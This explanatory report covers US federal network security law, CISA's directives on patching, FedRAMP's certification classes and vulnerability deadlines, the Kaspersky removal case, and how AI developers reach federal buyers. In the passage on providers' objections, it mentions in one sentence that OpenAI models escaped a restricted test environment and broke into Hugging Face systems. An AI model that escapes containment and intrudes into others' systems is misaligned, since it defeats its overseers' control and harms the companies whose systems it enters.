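# Federal network security rules, FedRAMP and the reach of government purchasing over AI developers

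## Which federal security rules apply, and whom do they bind?

The United States government secures its own computer networks under laws separate from its rules for private business. The central statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), makes each federal agency responsible for protecting its information and systems. Under FISMA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), issues binding security orders to civilian agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the technical standards, and the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses commercial cloud services once so that many agencies can rely on the result.

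All of these rules are directed at agencies. They reach companies because agencies keep much of their information on machines owned by others and need those suppliers' help to protect it. The rules reach AI developers in the same way as other cloud suppliers, when they sell agencies access to their models over a network. A developer with no federal customers, direct or indirect, has no obligations under these rules.

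### The agency's duty under FISMA

Congress passed FISMA in December 2014 to replace a 2002 statute with the same initials. Its core provision, section 3554 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, requires the head of each agency to provide security "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that would follow if someone read, altered, disrupted or destroyed the agency's data or systems without permission. The duty also covers information that others hold on the agency's behalf and systems that a contractor "or other organization" runs on its behalf.

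So if a department hires a company to run its payroll database, the department still has to protect that database. Section 3554 also requires an agency to cover systems that contractors provide or manage in its security programme, extend its security training to contractors' staff, and test its controls at least once a year. The agency must notify Congress of a major incident within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one has occurred. The section places none of these duties on the payroll company and gives the department no power to command it, so the department has a strong reason to write the contract carefully.

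The words "on behalf of" are hard to apply to cloud services. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* says that a commercial cloud service is usually a component an agency uses inside its own system, and not itself a federal information system. The rules for federal systems apply to the service itself only if the government built it, or if the provider operates it for the government under an explicit contract. This is FedRAMP's interpretation, not a court's, and it is somewhat at odds with the White House's definition of FedRAMP's scope, which depends on whether a service handles federal information on an agency's behalf. The question matters more to the provider than to the agency, which must protect its information wherever it is held. If FedRAMP's interpretation is right, the provider of an ordinary commercial service owes the government only what it has agreed to.

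### Who sets policy, who gives orders, who writes standards

Section 3553 of the U.S. Code, *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, divides the supervision of agencies' security between two officials. The Director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, sets security policy and oversees agencies' compliance. The Secretary of Homeland Security administers that policy. The Secretary's department runs the federal incident centre, gives agencies technical help and can hunt for intruders inside federal systems, with or without warning the agency.

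NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops the standards, and the Secretary of Commerce issues them under section 11331 of title 40. FISMA gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no authority to direct how Commerce writes them. The Secretary must also consult NIST on any directive that implements the standards and make sure that directives do not conflict with them.

Enforcement stays inside the executive branch. OMB can hold an agency to account under section 11303 of title 40, largely through the agency's budget, and each year the agency's inspector general or an outside auditor evaluates its security programme. Sections 3553 and 3554 do not provide for fines or authorise anyone to give orders to companies.

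Even the harshest measure that FISMA mentions binds the agency as customer. Agencies must comply with "exclusion and removal orders" under the public contracts title of the U.S. Code, which keep a risky supplier's products out of federal purchases or remove them from federal systems. The supplier loses the sales but is not told how to build its product. Congress followed the same pattern in December 2022 with the No TikTok on Government Devices Act, which required OMB to write standards for removing the app from agencies' equipment and placed no duties on ByteDance, the app's owner.

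### Binding operational directives and emergency directives

Section 3552 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions*, defines a binding operational directive (BOD) as "a compulsory direction to an agency". It must be intended to safeguard federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. It must also follow OMB's policies, and OMB's Director may revise or repeal a directive that does not. Under section 3553, a directive may set rules for reporting incidents, specify the contents of agencies' annual reports, require steps to deal with urgent risks, and impose other operational requirements that OMB or DHS finds necessary. The statute gives the power to issue directives to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who exercises it through CISA.

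Three groups of systems lie outside it:

- National security systems. These are systems for intelligence, cryptology linked to national security, the command of military forces, or weapons; systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions; and systems that hold classified information. An ordinary payroll or logistics system does not become a national security system by serving a military or intelligence mission.
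- Systems that the Department of Defense, or a contractor on its behalf, operates, if a breach of the information in them would have a "debilitating impact" on the department's mission.
- Systems of the intelligence agencies and their contractors that meet the same test for those agencies' missions.

The statute therefore draws its line between systems, but CISA usually describes it as a line between agencies. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, quotes a CISA official as saying, "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch." The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, drew the boundary the same way in *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020). An ordinary Defense Department system might fall within the Secretary of Homeland Security's power under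 the text of section 3553, but CISA does not claim that power, so "federal civilian agencies" is a fair description of who gets the orders.

Emergency directives rest on a separate provision, section 3553(h), which Congress added in 2015. The Secretary may issue one only in response to a known or suspected threat, vulnerability or incident that poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security, which is a narrower trigger than for a BOD. The Secretary may direct the head of the agency to take any lawful action with respect to the operation of the affected system, expressly including a system that another entity runs for the agency. The Secretary must state the reasons for the directive and its duration, use the least intrusive means, and limit the directive to the shortest practicable period. BODs have no such time limit. Systems that are exempt from BODs are also exempt from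 emergency directives.

Standing orders tend to absorb the temporary ones. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* that CISA had retired ten emergency directives from 2019 to 2024, because agencies had done the required work or because it was now covered by BOD 22-01, the standing directive on software flaws that attackers have already used. CISA (2026) has since reworked that directive as BOD 26-04.

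These provisions allow for informing companies but not for commanding them. The procedures for emergency directives must provide for notice to third parties whom a directive may affect, and DHS consults contractors on those procedures "as appropriate". The Secretary need not notify any private entity before issuing a BOD. In April 2024, CISA issued ED 24-02, which appears in its list *Cybersecurity Directives*, to address the risk from a foreign state's compromise of Microsoft's corporate email system, but the directive went to federal agencies, not to Microsoft. The law firm Wiley likewise notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the newest order, BOD 26-04, does not apply to federal contractors.

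### From impact level to security controls

FISMA requires proportionate security but does not define what is proportionate. NIST's publications, applied in a fixed order, provide that definition. FedRAMP explains the order in its guidance to cloud providers.

An agency begins with Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199. For each kind of information in a system, it rates the harm it would suffer from a loss of confidentiality (the wrong people read it), integrity (someone alters it) or availability (nobody can get at it). It rates each of the three low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic.

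FIPS 200, the standard on minimum security requirements, turns the three ratings into one. The overall impact level of the system is the highest of them:

impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

Suppose an agency keeps witnesses' home addresses in the same system as a public calendar of hearings. If it rates confidentiality high, integrity moderate and availability low, the whole system is high-impact, including the calendar. The agency therefore has an incentive to split the system in two, and FedRAMP encourages agencies to design their systems so that each cloud service matches the sensitivity of the information it handles.

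FIPS 200 then requires the agency to adopt security controls suited to that level. The controls come from NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a long catalogue of safeguards such as access restrictions, logging and incident response plans. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, gives a baseline of controls for each impact level, which the agency tailors to the system by adding some controls and justifying any it omits. The resulting list is specific enough for an assessor to check each safeguard. None of these documents by itself binds a private company, although many companies follow SP 800-53 voluntarily or because a customer wants them to.

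### How FedRAMP became law

Cloud computing made this procedure expensive, because every agency that wanted the same email service had to assess it against much the same controls. On 8 December 2011 the Federal Chief Information Officer, an official within OMB, set up FedRAMP by memorandum so that one assessment could serve many agencies. The programme had no statute of its own for its first eleven years.

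Congress enacted the FedRAMP Authorization Act on 23 December 2022 as section 5921 of that year's defence authorisation law. The Act added sections 3607 to 3616 to title 44. It placed FedRAMP in the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing and property agency, created a FedRAMP Board, and required OMB to define which cloud services the programme covers and when agencies must use it.

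OMB did so on 25 July 2024 in memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, by its then director, Young (2024). The memorandum rescinded the 2011 memorandum and replaced it with a new framework. FedRAMP's preface to the text (OMB, 2024) describes the result as a new programme with the old name and entirely different powers. Some documents that companies still circulate about FedRAMP describe the earlier arrangement.

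Under M-24-15, an agency must obtain and maintain a FedRAMP certification for any cloud service that creates, collects, processes, stores or maintains federal information on its behalf. The statute and the memorandum both use the older word, "authorization". The memorandum does not cover classified information or national security systems. It also exempts social media, search engines, single-agency systems that are not offered as a shared service, services that supply commercially available information without collecting any from the government, and minor services whose compromise would pose a negligible risk. Agencies must also put FedRAMP's security requirements into the relevant contracts, which is how the agency's duty starts to become the supplier's.

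Young also wanted FedRAMP to improve security beyond the government's own data. Agencies should use the same infrastructure as commercial customers, so that security improvements made for the government benefit everyone, and FedRAMP should not push cloud providers into building separate versions of their products for federal use. Young hoped suppliers would respond this way, but M-24-15 contains no means of compelling them to.

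The programme has grown quickly since. The memorandum put the total at a little over 300 cloud offerings in the thirteen years to 2024, while FedRAMP's *Timeline* records 144 certifications in the 2025 fiscal year alone. GSA also announced 20x, a newer and more automated route, that fiscal year.

The statute expires on 23 December 2027, five years after enactment, when section 5921(d) of the Act, which FedRAMP reprints, removes sections 3607 to 3616 from the Code. MeriTalk (2026), a news service on government technology, gives the expiry as the end of fiscal year 2027 (30 September), but the notes in the Code support the later date. MeriTalk also reported that Representative James Walkinshaw told a conference in July 2026 that Congress was drafting a reauthorisation and that both parties on the House Oversight Committee were working on it.

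A lapse of the Act would probably not end the programme. FedRAMP ran on an OMB memorandum from 2011 to 2022, and the Act expressly leaves OMB's and DHS's powers under FISMA intact, so OMB could presumably continue it the same way. But the programme would no longer be established in GSA by statute, and certifications would lose the legal presumption that makes them valuable.

### Certification and authority to operate

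Under section 3613(e) of the U.S. Code, *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, when a cloud service holds a FedRAMP certification, agencies must presume that the security assessment and supporting materials are adequate for use in their own decisions. An agency therefore may not demand that the provider prove everything again from the beginning. The presumption covers only the evidence, however, and the agency must still decide whether to run its own data on the service.

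That decision is the authority to operate, in which a senior agency official formally accepts responsibility for running a system at a level of risk the official considers tolerable. Under M-24-15, FedRAMP's director determines what risk is acceptable for a certification, and each agency's authorising official determines what risk is acceptable for the agency. A certified service has no federal users until at least one agency grants it an authority to operate.

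An agency can also set aside the presumption if its head finds a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond those in the certification, for instance because a particular law governs the data. It can do the same if it concludes that the material is "wholly or substantially deficient", but it must then record its reasons in the resulting package. The presumption holds only while the provider keeps up the continuous monitoring that FedRAMP requires after certification.

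The statute's presumption can make an agency accept a file as adequate, but it cannot make the agency buy the product. According to MeriTalk, Walkinshaw warned that progress could stall after certification because agencies lack staff, are unfamiliar with the new process or are unenthusiastic about it. He wanted more transparency about how certifications turn into authorities to operate.

FedRAMP's 2026 rules replaced the term "authorization" with "certification" so that people would stop confusing the programme's approval with an agency's authority to operate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The rules also replaced the levels Low, Moderate and High with four classes. Providers have been able to adopt the rules since 4 July 2026, and FedScoop (2026) reported that they become mandatory on 1 January 2027.

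| Class | Nearest older label | What the evidence is presumed adequate for |
|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Pilots, set-up and testing, and uses with very low risk, such as handling public information |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems; some moderate or high ones with compensating controls |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems; some high ones with compensating controls |
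| D | High | Most unclassified systems at any impact level |

According to FedRAMP, a class measures how much information about its security a provider has committed to give the government, how often and in what depth. FedRAMP explicitly rejects the description of classes as levels of security, which Davis Wright Tremaine uses. A company with excellent defences may stop at Class A or B because it does not want to pay for the reporting that Class C requires. An agency cannot simply match a class to a FIPS 199 rating, because FIPS 199 rates the harm the agency would suffer from a breach, while a class rates the evidence about a product. The words "most" and "some" in the table leave the agency's authorising official more discretion than M-24-15 provided for, since the memorandum tied the presumption directly to the impact level.

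FedRAMP has some power over certified providers. It can tell potential customers on its public marketplace about weaknesses that a provider has not fixed, and after a special review it can require changes as a condition of keeping the certification. Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Proposes Updates to Authorization Process* describes a proposal to revoke the certification of providers on the older route that fail to supply machine-readable documents by September 2027. A company whose certification is revoked loses its standing with federal buyers but can still sell the same service to everyone else.

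The table below shows the whole chain. A company has a duty only in the certification and contract rows, because it applied for certification or signed a contract.

| Instrument | Issuer | Who is legally bound | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA (44 U.S.C. 3553 and 3554) | Congress | Agency heads | OMB action under 40 U.S.C. 11303; scrutiny by inspectors general and Congress |
| FIPS 199 and 200, with SP 800-53 | Secretary of Commerce (FIPS); NIST (SP 800-53) | Agencies | As for FISMA |
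| Binding operational directive | DHS, through CISA | Federal civilian agencies | As for FISMA |
| Emergency directive | DHS, through CISA | The civilian agencies it addresses | As for FISMA |
| Memorandum M-24-15 | OMB | Agencies, including GSA as host of FedRAMP | OMB oversight |
| FedRAMP certification | FedRAMP, within GSA | A provider that has applied, for as long as it wants to keep the certification | Public notice of unresolved weaknesses; loss of certification |
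| Authority to operate | The agency's authorising official | The agency | The agency withdraws it and stops using the service |
| Contract | Agency and supplier | The supplier that signs, and the agency | Contract remedies; loss of the business |

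## How does an order to agencies become a duty for a cloud provider?

CISA's directives bind agencies, so they affect a cloud provider only through terms the provider has agreed to, either in a contract with an agency or as conditions of a FedRAMP certification. In June 2026 the government used both. President Trump signed an executive order on cyber threats from AI. CISA responded on 10 June with a directive to agencies about fixing software flaws, and on 16 June FedRAMP announced that certified providers must adopt matching rules by 7 December or eventually lose their certification.

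### From the executive order to the directive

The executive order instructed CISA to issue directives to agencies. It also set out a separate framework for frontier AI models. The order could not extend CISA's authority to companies, because a President can tell officials how to use the powers Congress gave them but cannot expand those powers.

CISA responded with BOD 26-04, *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. According to ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026), CISA believes that AI is "vastly increasing" the pace at which people discover flaws. CISA also warns in *BOD 26-04* (2026) that AI may leave defenders even less time to react after a software maker releases a patch. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it repairs, then attack everyone who has not yet installed it.

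BOD 26-04 revokes two earlier directives, ExecutiveGov reports. BOD 19-02, from 2019, covered systems reachable from the internet and gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. BOD 22-01, from 2021, created the KEV catalog, CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and set a deadline for agencies to fix each one. It also required agencies to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies faced no penalty for missing the deadlines.

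BOD 22-01 gave an agency the same due date for fixing a listed flaw whether the affected machine was a public web server or deep inside the agency's network. BOD 26-04 takes that difference into account.

### How BOD 26-04 sets a deadline

An agency must answer four questions about each flaw on each machine:

- Asset exposure: is the machine publicly exposed?
- KEV status: is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
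- Exploit automation: can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Technical impact: does a successful attack give the attacker total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every flaw listed in the public numbering system for vulnerabilities. The agency has to answer the question about exposure itself, because only the agency knows where its machines are, so it must keep an accurate inventory. CISA also requires agencies to tag their exposed machines, let CISA scan them, and attest every quarter to the internet addresses and domain names they expose.

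Four questions with two possible answers each give 16 combinations. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanning software, counts five levels of urgency among them. The table shows some of the combinations from InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*.

| Publicly exposed | In the KEV catalog | Automatable | Attacker's control | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for compromise |
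| Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | No | No | Total | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |

An agency can change its own deadline by changing one of the answers that determine it. For example, according to InfusionPoints, if a flaw is not in the catalog but is automatable and gives an attacker total control, the agency has three days to fix it on a publicly exposed machine and 60 days on one that is not exposed. Disconnecting a server from the internet is often faster than testing and installing a patch, so agencies have an incentive to disconnect it.

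The check for compromise, which CISA calls forensic triage, means looking for signs that an attacker got in before the agency installed the patch. "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor," CISA said, according to ABA Banking Journal. An intruder who has already created an account or copied a password no longer needs the original flaw. Suppliers' summaries differ on which combinations require the check. InfusionPoints includes some flaws outside the KEV catalog, while Tenable says the check is required for catalogued flaws that give total control. Under both summaries, a flaw that meets all four conditions requires the check.

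Few flaws should reach the top level. CISA's initial analysis of one agency found that only about 1% of its vulnerabilities had a three-day deadline, and agencies can leave most patches until the next system upgrade. One agency is weak evidence for a government-wide estimate, and the share could rise if AI helps attackers exploit more flaws and automate more attacks.

Agencies had until 7 August 2026 to update their policies, and they must begin to meet the new deadlines by 7 December. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* explains that CISA also told them to review their contracts with companies that support or operate agency systems. Agencies can bind their suppliers directly through contracts, but this is slow because each agency has to negotiate with each company. A supplier in the middle of a contract may also want more money before it accepts a three-day deadline.

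Companies outside these contracts got only advice. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, who "strongly encourages all partners" to adopt similar measures.

### How FedRAMP made the directive a condition of certification

FedRAMP can reach hundreds of cloud services at once by changing the conditions of certification. It had already passed BOD 22-01 on to providers, though under a different legal theory. In March 2022, it told all its approved providers that those who maintained federal information were within the directive's scope and had to implement it (FedRAMP, 2022). The change to their paperwork was small. FedRAMP added a column to the list they already kept of known weaknesses and plans to fix them, in which they answered "yes" or "no" to whether each weakness was in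 the KEV catalog.

The claim that BOD 22-01 itself covered providers is hard to reconcile with FISMA's definition of a directive and with FedRAMP's own later view of commercial cloud services. FedRAMP did not need that claim in 2026, because it imposed a duty that does not depend on how far CISA's authority extends. In notice NTC-0014, published six days after BOD 26-04, FedRAMP (2026) made two sets of its own rules mandatory for any provider that wants to obtain or keep a certification.

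FedRAMP had proposed the rules in the summer of 2025, introduced them on the 20x route later that year, and tested them with providers on the older Rev5 route from February to May 2026. It had planned to make them mandatory on 1 June 2027, with a grace period until 1 January 2028. NTC-0014 brought the start forward by almost six months, to 7 December 2026, and the end of the grace period forward by about ten months, to 7 March 2027. During the grace period, a provider that does not yet follow the rules can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, and all agencies receive notice of the plan. FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification of any service not following the rules after 7 March.

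FedRAMP said it made the change because CISA "will not accept slow incremental adoption" of better methods. It also concluded that the monthly scans most Rev5 providers relied on could not give agencies the assurance they would need under BOD 26-04. A provider that scans once a month could easily miss a three-day deadline before it knew the flaw existed.

FedRAMP designed its rules to cover each of CISA's four questions, some more strictly than CISA does. Providers must assess whether an attacker could reach a flaw over the internet, which FedRAMP considers a broader test than public exposure. They must also assume that an attacker can automate the attack unless they have evidence otherwise. FedRAMP says it confirmed with CISA that providers who follow the rules will meet or exceed what BOD 26-04 expects for protecting federal information. Agencies can therefore rely on a provider's compliance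 with FedRAMP's rules instead of checking each cloud service against the directive themselves.

### What providers have to do

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) contains the main requirements. FedRAMP's companion set, *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting*, covers how providers decide which flaws are likely to affect federal customers and whom they tell.

Providers must continuously search for weaknesses, using methods that include scans, penetration tests, bug bounties and monitoring of their own suppliers. They must then evaluate, track, report and deal with what they find. FedRAMP's broad definition of a vulnerability includes failures in the detection process itself and statements in a provider's security documents that no longer match how a safeguard works.

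FedRAMP also "strongly discourages" providers from having a compliance department run a separate process for federal reporting, unless that process takes its data directly from the teams that maintain the service. A shared process would give commercial customers the faster repairs too, which was an aim of M-24-15, but a provider that runs a separate federal version of its service could still limit those repairs to that version.

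The time a provider has to respond to a flaw depends on the certification class, whether the flaw is likely to be exploitable and reachable from the internet, and how much it could harm agencies. The provider estimates that harm using a "potential agency impact N-rating" (PAIN), with PAIN-5 the most severe. The table shows some of these periods.

| Flaw | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
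| PAIN-5, likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| PAIN-5, likely exploitable, not reachable from the internet | 8 days | 4 days | 1 day |
| PAIN-5, not likely exploitable | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| PAIN-3, likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| PAIN-2, likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | 96 days | 48 days | 24 days |

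### The same flaw at an agency and at a provider

Suppose a flaw turns up in a widely used remote-access gateway, which staff use to log in from home. Attackers are already exploiting the flaw, so CISA has put it in the KEV catalog. They can automate the whole attack, and it gives them total control of the gateway, which has to be on the internet to work. The flaw meets all four of CISA's conditions, so an agency that runs one of these gateways has three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in.

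Suppose a cloud provider has the same gateway at the edge of a certified service, evaluates the flaw on Tuesday morning and rates it PAIN-5. Under FedRAMP's timetable, a Class D provider should respond by Tuesday night, a Class C provider by Thursday and a Class B provider by Saturday.

These periods are not directly comparable with the agency's three days. They start when the provider evaluates the flaw, so a provider that is slow to evaluate it gains time. A provider can also meet them without eliminating the flaw if it reduces the risk to agencies enough to lower the flaw's rating, for example by blocking the vulnerable function or restricting who can connect.

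The FedRAMP rating also differs from CISA's fourth question because it measures how much harm agencies would suffer, rather than how much control an attacker would gain over the machine. If the gateway protected only a minor part of the service, a provider could reasonably rate the flaw PAIN-3, which would give a Class B provider 32 days, while an agency with the same gateway would still have three days.

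A separate rule closes much of this gap for flaws in CISA's KEV catalog. Providers should remediate these flaws by the catalog's due dates, even if they have already fully mitigated them. FedRAMP uses "remediate" to mean removing the flaw entirely, so a workaround is not enough.

Agencies and providers can still have different deadlines for a flaw that is exposed, automatable and gives an attacker total control but is not yet in the catalog. By InfusionPoints' account of BOD 26-04, an agency would have three days to fix it. A Class B provider would have four days even if the flaw had the most severe rating, and there would be no catalog date to shorten that period. FedRAMP says in NTC-0014 that a provider following its rules "will meet the timelines" in the directive, but on these figures a Class B provider could follow the rules and still miss the three-day deadline. FedRAMP also says that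 its periods are maximums and that providers should act much faster.

### Where the obligation weakens

FedRAMP's rules use capitalised verbs to show how firmly each rule binds. Under the convention used in internet standards, "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, while "SHOULD" allows a party to depart from a rule if it has a good reason and has considered the consequences.

Providers MUST run the detection and response process promptly, but they only SHOULD meet the periods in the table and remediate KEV-listed flaws by CISA's due dates. In NTC-0014, FedRAMP had described the KEV rule more firmly, writing that it "requires" remediation on the directive's timetable unless there are valid technical reasons not to remediate. Both versions allow justified exceptions, so they can be reconciled, but the final wording is weaker because it does not limit exceptions to technical reasons. The list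 of changes in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) shows that the 13 October 2026 update added cross-references to NIST's controls and kept the word "SHOULD".

Most of the firm deadlines in these rules are for verification rather than for fixing problems. Providers in Classes B, C and D must verify their non-machine resources, such as written procedures, at least every three months. On the 20x route, Class B providers must verify the state of their machines every seven days, and Class C providers every three days. On the Rev5 route, Class C and D providers must do so once a month.

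The difference affects when FedRAMP can revoke a certification. A provider that refuses to adopt the process has broken a mandatory rule. It is much less clear that a provider has broken one if it runs the process, takes nine days to deal with a flaw that had a two-day period, and records a plausible reason. FedRAMP could argue that a long series of such delays breaks the mandatory requirement to respond "promptly", but it would have to show this from the facts. An agency that wants a firm deadline is better served by its own contract, which can make the period an obligation and include a remedy for missing it.

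Some flexibility is reasonable because installing an untested patch can take down a service many agencies depend on, and the software maker may not have released a patch yet. Under a rule with no exceptions, the provider would have to choose between an outage and a breach of its conditions. The weakness of "SHOULD" is that the provider is the first to judge whether its reason for not complying is good enough.

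### How FedRAMP enforces its conditions

FedRAMP has shown that it can get a response from almost every provider by threatening to revoke certifications. But in 2025 it learned that it could not reach many providers. According to FedRAMP (2026), its messages about an emergency directive, ED 25-03, "systematically failed" to get through because providers had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. From January 2026 it required every provider to maintain a working security inbox and began testing these inboxes each quarter.

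FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reported in April that 80% of providers had responded. The July test was the first in which failure had immediate consequences. Providers of 652 services (99%) responded. FedRAMP named the ten services whose providers had not and began the process of revoking their certifications. The ten included products from Accenture Federal Services, CGI Federal and Forcepoint, so FedRAMP did not spare large contractors. The providers had until 4 August to submit a corrective action plan.

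The threat of revocation probably explains part of the rise from 80% to 99%, but FedRAMP also sent repeated reminders to the providers that had not answered and asked their agency customers to help find them. Filling in a form also takes far less work than reorganising how a company finds and fixes flaws, so the July result is weak evidence of how many providers will meet the December deadline. FedRAMP did use the test to prepare for that deadline, since the form in its *Emergency Test* (2026) required each provider to confirm that it would adopt the new vulnerability rules by 7 December.

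FedRAMP uses the same inboxes to pass on CISA's emergency directives, which leave less time for rule-making. In April 2026 it sent providers questions about an updated version of ED 25-03. Providers had until 29 April to describe the affected systems and what they had done about them, and FedRAMP said it would publicly identify those that did not follow its inbox rules. CISA's order again applied only to agencies, but they could not comply without information from their cloud providers. FedRAMP collected that information once so that each agency did not have to ask every provider.

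### Providers' progress and objections

In mid-November 2026, with about three weeks left, cloud providers were "scrambling" to adopt the new practices, according to Doubleday's *FedRAMP pushes new cyber vulnerability rules to keep pace with AI*. FedRAMP's public notices show that on 10 November it announced plans to use the next inbox test to collect information on providers' progress, and to take corrective action. It published a page of migration resources the same day.

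When a provider moves to the new process, it changes which reports its agency customers receive and how often it meets with them. FedRAMP's *How should cloud service providers transition from the traditional POA&M process* says providers should tell their agencies about the changes in advance and update any agreement on continuous monitoring, but should not email FedRAMP about the move.

Some companies have objected that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, replied in July that companies that cannot fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). He spoke shortly after OpenAI's models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.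 Waterman argued that AI-driven attacks require companies to bring their security and engineering teams together, and that companies that do not invest in security will fail.

In his reply, he accepts that some providers may leave the federal market. That is a reasonable position for a buyer, since a supplier's staff shortage does not reduce the harm to an agency whose data has been stolen. But he does not address the fact that agencies would have fewer services to choose from, or that small companies would probably find the deadlines harder to meet than large ones. His position is also stricter than FedRAMP's own rules, which allow a provider that misses a deadline for a good reason to keep its certification.

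### Orders to remove a product: the Kaspersky case

DHS, CISA's parent department, can also use a directive to end the government's use of a product. The best-known example is BOD 17-01, issued on 13 September 2017 against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The government was concerned about Kaspersky's possible ties to Russian intelligence. Antivirus software needs wide access to the files on a computer, so a hostile state that controlled it could read many of them.

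DHS addressed *Binding Operational Directive BOD-17-01* (2017) to all executive departments and agencies. The web version, CISA's *BOD 17-01*, gave them 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems and 60 days to plan their removal. After 90 days they had to begin removing the products, unless DHS told them otherwise, and then report every 30 days until they had finished.

The directive covered systems that contractors ran on agencies' behalf, so an agency had to remove the software from those machines too. A contractor might therefore have to replace its antivirus software even though DHS had not ordered it to. Faegre Drinker's *US Government Restricts the Use of Kaspersky Cybersecurity Software* told clients that the directive applied to contractors whose services involved federal information systems, and advised them to check their own vendors. Strictly, the directive bound only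 the agencies, but the advice was sensible for a company that wanted to keep its contract.

DHS's directive, BOD 17-01, did not cover Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products or Kaspersky's threat intelligence and training services. Before DHS issued the directive, GSA had removed Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors on 11 July 2017, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017). That made new purchases harder but did not take the software off machines that already had it.

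Congress soon went further with section 1634 of the defence authorisation law signed in December 2017, which banned every part of the federal government from using Kaspersky's hardware, software or services as of 1 October 2018. The ban included the military and intelligence systems that a DHS directive cannot reach, and products that Kaspersky had only partly developed. A 2018 clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's common purchasing rules, extended the ban to contractors. They could not supply Kaspersky products to the government or use them to develop what they delivered under the contract. They also had to include the same terms in their subcontracts, so the ban reached companies that had never dealt with an agency.

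Kaspersky sued over both measures. It argued that DHS had violated administrative procedure law in issuing the directive, and that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws. A federal district court dismissed both cases in May 2018, and the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissals that November in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security*.

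The appeals court held that section 1634 was a protective measure, not a punishment. It reasoned that Congress had a legitimate interest in the security of federal systems and could act on a risk without first proving that Kaspersky had done anything wrong. The court also gave weight to the law's limited burden, since Kaspersky could still sell to everyone except the federal government. It held that Kaspersky lacked standing, the right to bring a case, to challenge the directive, BOD 17-01. Striking down the directive would not have helped the company, because section 1634 would still have kept its products out of federal systems.

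The court therefore never decided whether DHS had used its power lawfully. A supplier facing a removal order today could still argue that DHS had acted on too little evidence or without a fair procedure, unless Congress had since imposed its own ban. DHS anticipated some of these arguments in 2017, when it acknowledged in its public notice that the directive might harm commercial interests and gave Kaspersky an opportunity to respond in writing.

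Kaspersky could still sell antivirus software to American households and businesses for nearly seven years after BOD 17-01. The federal bans may have damaged its reputation with those customers, but they did not apply to purchases outside the government's supply chain. The Department of Commerce ended most of that business in 2024 by prohibiting the company from providing antivirus and cybersecurity products in the United States or to US persons. It used separate powers over technology from foreign adversaries, which do not depend on the government being a customer.

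## How do AI developers get FedRAMP certification?

A developer can let a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google run its model for federal agencies on a platform that already has FedRAMP certification, or it can get certification for a service that it runs itself. Whoever holds the certification has to fix flaws, file reports and answer FedRAMP's messages, so a developer that relies on a host may have no duties to FedRAMP.

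### Models on another company's platform

FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and a model alone is not a cloud service. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tells public-sector customers that models are software components and that customers stay compliant through the platform that hosts the models.

Amazon offers Claude to agencies in its government cloud through Bedrock, its service for running AI models. FedScoop reported that Amazon received federal authorizations for agencies to use Claude and Meta's Llama models in high-sensitivity systems. Google hosts Claude at the same FedRAMP level, High, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI*. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT that agencies can host themselves on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

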